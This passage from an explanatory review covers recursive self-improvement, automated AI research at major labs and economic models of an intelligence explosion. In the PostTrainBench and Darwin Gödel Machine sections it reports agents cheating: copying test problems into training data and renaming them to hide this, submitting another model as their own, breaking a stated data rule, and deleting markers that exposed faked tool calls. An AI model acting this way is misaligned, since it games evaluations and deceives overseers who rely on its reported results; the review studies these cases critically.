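In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mainly on equation puzzles, where it rose from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When an agent gave equations less weight in training, the internal score for equations fell but the leaderboard score didn't. The meta agent concluded that the internal test had become misleading. For round 4, it asked for changes that might raise the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one. This produced the best leaderboard score of the campaign.

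Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that an automated system can make discoveries about its own methods as well as optimise a fixed score. That is partly right, but the designers had told the meta agent, in its permanent instructions, to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The agent usefully worked out where the internal test went wrong and what to do about it, but only because it had a second test to compare with the first. The gain after the change of policy was also just one point, and nobody has repeated the campaign.

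"Without a human" also needs some qualification, because people wrote the starting code. That code already scored 0.80, so the agents added six points. They gained two points in each of the first two rounds and one in each of the last two, so progress did not speed up as the search policy improved. The system checked its leaderboard score after every round, so the leaderboard wasn't a completely fresh test. The team later ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results for comparison.

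### What happens without the starting code

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the harder task of improving a small pretrained model's performance on a benchmark, with internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. The agents had to find the data and write the training code themselves. The study used four pretrained models, with between 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

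In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to train a model on about 203,000 programming examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours. It cut the set to 20,000, fixed a missing-file error that kept the model from loading, and then trained again on 30,000 examples. The model's score on a coding test rose from zero to 37.3%. The agent's model calls cost $4.62.

The overall results were well below human standards:

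| Model tested | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no examples in the prompt | 7.5% |
| Pretrained model, a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| After post-training by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official post-trained version | 51.1% |

The second row shows that putting a few examples in the prompt produces much of the improvement the agents achieved. Rank and colleagues expect the first gains, up to about 30%, to be relatively easy, because pretrained models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. The hyperagents' results had a similar weakness.

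Models trained by agents sometimes beat the official versions on a narrow task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. The comparison favors the agent because it had to improve only one skill, while Google was training a general assistant.

Scores on *PostTrainBench* have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of what Opus 4.6 scored about six months later. The version of the paper for ICML, a major machine-learning conference, reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* reported a system that beat every other automated method on all four models. With this system, one of the smallest models came close to the official version's 68.9% on code generation.

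Some agents cheated. Rank and colleagues used a language model to inspect the runs, and it flagged Opus 4.6 for contaminated training data 12 times in 84 runs. In one case the agent had copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, apparently to hide them. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official post-trained model as its own work.

After two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. At about seven hours, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text available to the model. The highest-scoring agent was flagged for cheating most often. Runs caught cheating received the untrained model's score, but in a closed loop without checks for cheating, they would have looked like progress.

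### Which gains came back to the improver

In their survey, Chen and colleagues observe that in automated research, improvement "compounds across systems, not within one". That describes most of this work:

| System | What got better | Did the gain return to the improver? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini's training speed, chips and data centres | Yes, indirectly | Until a new Gemini or chip was ready |
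| Autoresearch | A small language model | No | – |
| A-Evolve-Training | Nemotron, and the search policy | Only the search policy | One round |
| PostTrainBench agents | Small language models | No | – |

AlphaEvolve is the best candidate for a system that has improved itself, because it runs on Gemini and made Gemini faster to train. But faster training doesn't by itself make a model better at proposing edits. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, so it benefits if Google spends the saved computing time on more training or starts its next model earlier. Either way, the benefit comes only with a new Gemini, which probably takes months. The benefit from a better chip takes longer, because Google has to manufacture the chip first.

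The amount of training time AlphaEvolve saves also matters. If each new version of Gemini let AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1%, and a new version appeared every six months, training would take 9.6% less time after five years. The engineering time saved on each kernel is available for other work much sooner, but people still choose which kernel to work on and how to score it.

A-Evolve-Training fed its gains back into the improvement process faster. The search policy from one round guided the next, so part of the system doing the improving changed within a campaign of several weeks. But the trained Nemotron model didn't take over any of the agents' work, and the agents' own models stayed the same.

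A newer paper, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), tries to supply that missing step. It describes a way to produce large numbers of post-training tasks, record agents' attempts at them, and train a model on the records to make it better at post-training. Most other attempts to raise PostTrainBench scores improve the harness, whereas RSI-Dojo changes the weights of the model that does the post-training. If that model then produced better training for its successor, that would be recursive self-improvement proper.

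## AI laboratories automating their own research

The companies that build the largest AI models now use those models to help build the next ones, so the system that improves itself is the whole laboratory. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published figures on how much of the work their agents do. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but estimates of the effect on progress range from no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind to a doubling of its pace at Anthropic. People still make most of the decisions about the goals of the research.

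### Anthropic's code and experiments

By May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude writes and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include files that other software generates.

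The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Engineers also use Claude for jobs they would otherwise never have started. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

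In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much they produced with the model Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median estimate was four times as much. Anthropic suspects that the real figure was lower, and surveys like this are weak evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

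Fixed tests are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

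This resembles a swap test because every model starts from the same code. It shows that the later models are much better at this kind of work. Anthropic points out that the multiples mean little, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code was. AlphaEvolve saved only about 1% on a training process that Google's engineers had already tuned.

In another project, Anthropic gave a team of agents an open research problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the score of the weak supervisor on its own. The ceiling was the score of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Anthropic measured how much of the difference a method recovered:

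gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, these results would correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

The agents had a large advantage in time, since two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours together. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the ones a laboratory most needs to supervise. People had also chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

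### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent work for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000.

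The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents run. A researcher who leaves four agents running for a little over six hours reaches it, whether the agents solve four problems or all get stuck. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that the figure is easy to misread as three extra researchers for every human one.

OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics. An AI classifier sorted the agents' tasks into successes and failures, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least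 once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

That fits the definition of an intern, which includes human direction, but it is far from a closed loop. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

OpenAI's staff are each running more experiments, with a record number in August 2026. They also ask fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, apparently because agents can now answer many of them. However, OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. The company expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest.

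### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind gave a more sober assessment in October 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on a new model, lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as its first finding. The second is that AI is automating some components of the research while people remain involved. Both can be true, because a few steps can get much faster without much effect on the time from an idea to a finished model.

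Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from a Chinese business and technology site, gives figures for one such component, writing code. As of September, AI made 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes. Yet only 11.9% of merge requests, the bundles in which engineers submit changes, counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1% still needed human steering or contributions.

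That category includes both changes for which someone typed three short prompts and changes for which someone rewrote a core part of the program. A "fully autonomous" change may have involved two rounds of instructions. The figure therefore shows that people take part in most changes, but not how much they contribute.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The interview followed Google's release of four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

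Part of the difference comes from the definition, which varies between companies (ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

AI can contribute heavily to every new model without speeding up progress. Suppose each model takes 50% more work than the one before, and AI does a third of that work. People then do as much work as they did for the previous model, so the new one takes just as long. It would have taken longer without AI.

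Timing could also explain some of the difference. The October report came out with the first of the four models, so progress might have sped up afterwards. But a few weeks of releases would be poor evidence of that, especially since the four models differ partly in how they trade speed against depth.

### Why code, hours and progress diverge

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the share of AI-written new code across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in the latest count. These figures don't measure how much faster the company works.

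One reason is Amdahl's law, which limited the value of AlphaEvolve's faster kernel and applies equally to people. If coding takes up a share *p* of a researcher's time, and AI makes it *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of time originally spent coding | Overall speed-up if coding is 8 times as fast | Overall speed-up if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
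| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 5.9 times | 20 times |

Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck, and the company has introduced an automated reviewer. A test on past changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that the company's developers still have to check AI-written code line by line, because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work.

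The eightfold rise in code suggests that the nature of the work has changed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that faster coding could raise the amount of code only so far if other work were a strict bottleneck. If every research project needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thinking, and coding and thinking each originally took half the time, even instant coding would allow only twice as many projects, and so twice as much code. For an eightfold rise, researchers would have had to spend at least 87.5% of their time coding beforehand. More likely, they now write more code per project, and some of the extra code is presumably worth less. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling, but this part of his argument relies only on simple arithmetic.

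Even a real gain in researchers' output doesn't carry over fully into better models, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through higher staff productivity would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. If that gain was fourfold, the estimate implies that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess of about five times.

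The choice makes a large difference. As a rough illustration, suppose that computing resources stay the same and the rate of progress rises with the staff's speed raised to some fixed power. If working five times as fast doubles the rate of progress, working four times as fast multiplies it by 1.8. If doubling it requires working forty times as fast, working four times as fast multiplies it by only 1.3. Nobody has measured the relationship well enough to tell which assumption is closer, so estimates that start from the models' capabilities are more useful.

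### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, interviewing about 15 staff and examining internal data. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

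METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
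| The index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 1.4 fits poorly with the main estimate. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The index can't show what caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, this guess implies that it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without help from AI.

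The estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

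Anthropic's public estimate in August had been lower, stating that AI had sped up its research considerably but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low.

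Public records had shown no such change by August 2026. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined records for training small models efficiently, including the nanoGPT language model. AI had contributed to some of the records, but they were not falling noticeably faster. Discoveries in mathematics and of software vulnerabilities, however, had clearly sped up. METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle". One possible explanation is that the large laboratories have better models and far more computing power than the people who compete for these records.

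### The choice of what to research

Anthropic finds that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but remains much weaker at choosing goals. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of research that AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal records, grouped them into 542 categories and rated them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

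By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least collaborating on more than 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task under human supervision, after someone has chosen the task and written a high-level prompt. The ratings came from Claude models, one of which studied how staff did the work while another judged how automated it was.

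Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was given the session's outcome, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model's proposal beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

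This is real progress, but the researchers had made a poor choice in every case. In another 127 cases where the researcher's next step was good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If models have the better suggestion 64% of the time when the researcher chooses poorly and 20% when the researcher chooses well, they would do better more than half the time overall only if over 68% of researchers' decisions were poor. The judge also saw only the results of the researcher's choice, so it had to estimate how the model's suggestion would have worked out.

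OpenAI states that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning also makes up a very small fraction of the text that coding agents produce there, but this is weak evidence that people do the planning, since choosing an experiment takes far fewer words than programming it.

Anthropic argues that the role left to humans, choosing research directions, may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. Even if Claude never became good at choosing directions, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

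This is persuasive for experiments that need little computing power, but less so for large ones. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a year, and ten of them lead to improvements. If agents prepared the experiments instantly, the laboratory would still get ten improvements a year. It would get 20 if the agents chose experiments that were twice as likely to succeed. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important constraint as AI removes other bottlenecks, which would make choosing experiments well more valuable.

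Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that AI agents at Google DeepMind now control part of the laboratory's computing budget, decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model and carry them out. The company hasn't disclosed how large that part is, and Kavukcuoglu thinks full recursive self-improvement is still far away.

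## What these efforts share and how much they matter for AGI

The eight efforts described so far span fifty years and share few methods. But most of them stalled either because nobody could trust the evaluator or because the improver couldn't find good changes.

| Effort | What could change | What judged the changes | Did gains feed the next round? | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Heuristics and the slots that held them | Simulated battles, worth scores and Lenat | Yes, for some heuristics | Changes to its control code failed, and each new field needed concepts entered by hand |
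| Learning to learn | Learning rules, weights and optimisers | Rewards and training results | In a few systems | Self-applied versions stayed small; elsewhere a hand-written procedure did the improving |
| Gödel machine | All of its software | Proof | Only on paper | Nobody built one |
| Löb's theorem and trust in successors | The successor's software | Proof | Only on paper | Every solution had drawbacks |
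| AERA | Models and subgoals | The accuracy of its predictions | Partly | The basic learning procedure stayed fixed |
| Agents that rewrite their own code | The harness | Benchmarks | Yes | Gains levelled off around a frozen base model |
| Systems that improve training | Kernels, training code and other models | Speed tests and model scores | Slowly or not at all | About 1% off Gemini's training time; larger gains on models that did no improving |
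| Automated laboratories | Almost any part of AI development | Tests, benchmarks and staff | Yes | Still going, with people choosing the goals |

### Good judges and competent improvers

The Gödel machine is much better at evaluating changes to itself than at finding them. It must prove that a rewrite is an improvement before making it, so it never accepts a bad one if its axioms are true, but a blind search would probably never find the proof. Language-model agents, by contrast, readily propose sensible changes to their own code, but the tests used to evaluate those changes are easier to cheat than a proof. One Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that exposed its fake tool calls.

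EURISKO had a good judge for its fleets, in simulated battles, but a poor one for its heuristics, as H59 showed.

Two later experiments help separate these factors. STOP used the same tests with different language models, and the improvers got better with GPT-4 but worse with GPT-3.5. In A-Evolve-Training, the agents were competent enough, but an internal test misled them for one round.

Chen and colleagues see the same pattern across the 1,250 papers in their survey. They rank evaluators from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's assessment of its own work, and observe that self-improvement tends to be stronger where the evaluator is stronger. They also suggest that researchers favor areas where tests are easy to run, so part of the pattern may reflect what researchers have chosen to study.

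Research is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues describe ResearchArena, in which coding agents carried out whole research projects. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR. Reviewers who also examined the underlying work found those scores too optimistic. A laboratory that chose research agents by their manuscripts alone would partly be selecting for persuasive writing.

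### What reached today's models

Very little of the older work helped to build today's strongest models. No leading laboratory has reported training a model with the methods of EURISKO, AERA or the Gödel machine, and hand-designed optimisers are still the usual choice. DeltaNet is a partial exception, because Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an open-weight language model from 2025, uses a version of it. But DeltaNet lacks self-reference. Irie and colleagues compared it with their self-modifying network, which has not caught on.

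Recent work has had more influence. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training, and AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chan, Winter and colleagues write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models generating their own attempts and learning from which ones succeed. This is self-improvement, though people still design the training procedure.

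Most of the remaining progress came from ordinary research and spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have also reduced the computing needed for a given ability, by a factor of about three a year for pretraining alone and perhaps ten for the whole process. Until very recently, people produced nearly all of these gains.

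The systems that did the improving got most of their ability from sources other than recursive self-improvement. Similarly, a better base model raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on the Polyglot coding benchmark more than self-improvement did.

### A road to AGI, or something that follows it

Yudkowsky's seed AI was meant to reach general intelligence through RSI. In 2003, deep learning didn't work, and nothing else worked very well either. Soares and Bensinger recall in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022) that it was reasonable then to expect that people would have to understand intelligence first. Someone who did could write a small, clean program and let it do the rest of the work.

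Jeff Clune, who later helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, proposed a different approach in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for "AI-generating algorithms". Clune wanted AI systems to learn their own architectures and learning algorithms and to generate their own training environments. People would then not have to discover every component of general intelligence and work out how to combine them. The precedent is evolution, which produced human intelligence without anyone first working out how intelligence works.

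Soares and Bensinger think that general ability may come before RSI. People might "fumble their way" to AGI by methods they don't understand, and the resulting system might be too complicated to improve itself much at first. On this view, RSI explains why AI wouldn't stop at the human level, whatever method got it there. They still find it plausible that an early general system could get a large boost from working on its own design.

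They also say that MIRI emphasised RSI mainly to answer people who thought AI could never far exceed humans. A commenter disputed this, pointing out that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had intended to build a seed AI. Both accounts could be partly right, because MIRI could have planned to build one and also used RSI in its arguments.

So far, events fit Soares and Bensinger's order better. Large-scale training produced models with broad abilities, and those models then became useful for AI research. But laboratories now use parts of Clune's programme too. At a July 2025 workshop organised by the Washington-based Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than one person could have made without them. The example comes from the workshop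 report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026).

If RSI comes late, its importance depends mostly on whether the gains compound.

### When gains compound

Good's argument lacked a premise about how hard each improvement is compared with the last. Economists now express that difficulty as a number, *r*, which is how many times software ability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Ability here usually means efficiency, so a doubling halves the computing needed for the same result.

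Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort grows in step with ability. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it. The time needed is therefore multiplied by

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

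| Doubling | Its length if *r* = 1.2 | Total time | Its length if *r* = 0.7 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 1 year | 12 months | 1 year |
| 5th | 7.6 months | 4.0 years | 3.3 years | 9.9 years |
| 10th | 4.2 months | 6.3 years | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 20th | 1.3 months | 8.3 years | 283 years | 1,097 years |

With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, so the total time stays under 110 months no matter how many doublings there are. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves, but after a few decades so slowly that hardly anyone would notice.

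No real process could follow the first case forever, because *r* has to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that once AI can do AI research, software could improve by another 6 to 16 powers of ten, or roughly 20 to 53 doublings. Even 20 doublings would be enough for everything in the table.

### Estimates of *r*

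Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which measures research effort by the number of people publishing in a field. Its central estimates for three areas of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which progress would fade. Earlier modelling, including *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, drew heavily on a 2024 paper by Besiroglu and colleagues.

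Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that full automation could make progress ten times faster in about a year and a half. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before.

This 76% depends on an odd assumption. Their formula has a separate term, λ, for how much faster research goes when more people work at once, and they set it to 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Models of research usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The table above uses 1. With λ = 1 and the same *r* of about 1.39, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That would still be very fast, so the value of *r* matters more than correcting λ.

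Chan and colleagues give reasons why *r* could be lower or higher than estimated. It could be lower with a fixed stock of chips, because computing power grew rapidly during the years behind the estimates and some apparent software progress may have depended on that growth. The Transformer, for example, helps large models much more than small ones. But *r* could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements to post-training and harnesses. They also treat better researchers as if they were merely more numerous, although many mediocre researchers may not be able to do what one brilliant researcher can.

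*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the last two effects. Efficiency provides more copies of an AI researcher, while capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people still had to do 10% of the work and nothing could substitute for it, even unlimited copies could make research at most ten times faster. If a doubling of the technology halved the human share, that limit would rise to 20 times. If it reduced the share only from 10% to 9.3%, the limit would be 10.7 times. AI systems could therefore become far more efficient without speeding up research much.

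### Are the gains compounding now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this without assuming full automation. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. In their model it would if

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × ability gained from better algorithms > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. This is close to an estimate of *r*, but it counts computing as well as people. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect.

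Doubling efficiency therefore has to double research effort, which works out to roughly 15% more effort per index point. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7.

The gain so far appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefits of AI coding tools were still unclear. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive since then, which Anthropic thinks is too high an estimate, the gain would be 9% per point, and research would have become around ten times as productive at the threshold.

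This doesn't conflict with METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, because AI can speed up research even if each further speed-up still depends on more chips and staff. The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. They note OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is rough, and a modest error in any of its three terms could change the answer.

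### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

All of this assumes that a laboratory can use more AI researchers without more computing power for their experiments. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually caps progress.

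Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how strongly the companies shifted towards computing as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that computing and researchers can easily replace each other.

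Because a laboratory that builds larger models may also need larger experiments, they then changed their measure to count how many experiments near the size of its biggest models it could run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

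The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs, though different definitions may explain part of the gap. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be invalid, especially the second.

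A low elasticity would still leave room for a considerable speed-up. If computing and thinking have equal weight in the standard formula and the elasticity is σ, unlimited thinking multiplies research output by

2^(σ / (1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.83, the multiplier is about 30, the ceiling that Tom Davidson of Forethought gives in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. A laboratory at that ceiling could do a decade of software research in four months. The multiplier falls to 2 at σ = 0.5 and to 1, meaning no gain, at σ = 0.

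A commenter objected to Davidson's formula, arguing that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson accepted this objection to the simple formula but thought it was weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest models.

There is some evidence for that version. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

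ability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until *T* grows.

The evidence they cite fits a milder case. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that pretraining algorithms became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient for the largest models. The small-scale progress suggests that algorithms could keep improving if training compute stopped growing, but the bigger gains have depended on larger training runs.

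### Learning without outside signals

Even with unlimited computing, a system that learns only from itself needs some way to tell better from worse. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that an agent in a closed system can master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches the real goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and resources. Schaul proposes using language games, each with its own rules and scoring, to supply the feedback and broad experience.

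Hector Zenil is more pessimistic. As Chen and colleagues summarise his result, language models that train on their own output can't improve without limit unless they keep receiving an outside signal or also build symbolic models.

The two positions overlap. A proof checker can supply reliable feedback inside a closed system, which satisfies part of Schaul's first condition, and it is also a symbolic component of the kind Zenil's result allows. Neither position suggests that a model can steadily improve by using agreement among its own outputs as feedback. Zenil's result is a strong objection to pure self-training, but only a weak objection to automated research, because a laboratory isn't a closed system in this sense. It constantly gets results from experiments, users and software tests.

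Experiments support the distinction. Zhang and colleagues' *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* cites findings that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that revision can make their answers worse. Training each generation of models on the output of earlier ones can also cause model collapse, in which the data loses variety and the models get worse.

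Zhang and colleagues compare this with John von Neumann's idea that there is "a minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative". A machine below this threshold can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself. They suggest that the equivalent threshold for a language model is the ability to simulate its own workings and predict what a change would do, and they find no evidence that current models have this ability in full.

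That may matter for a model working alone, but it seems less important when a system can make a change and measure the result, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Human researchers improve neural networks the same way, even though they can't simulate the networks in their heads.

### What experts disagree about

CSET's workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of automation in mind:

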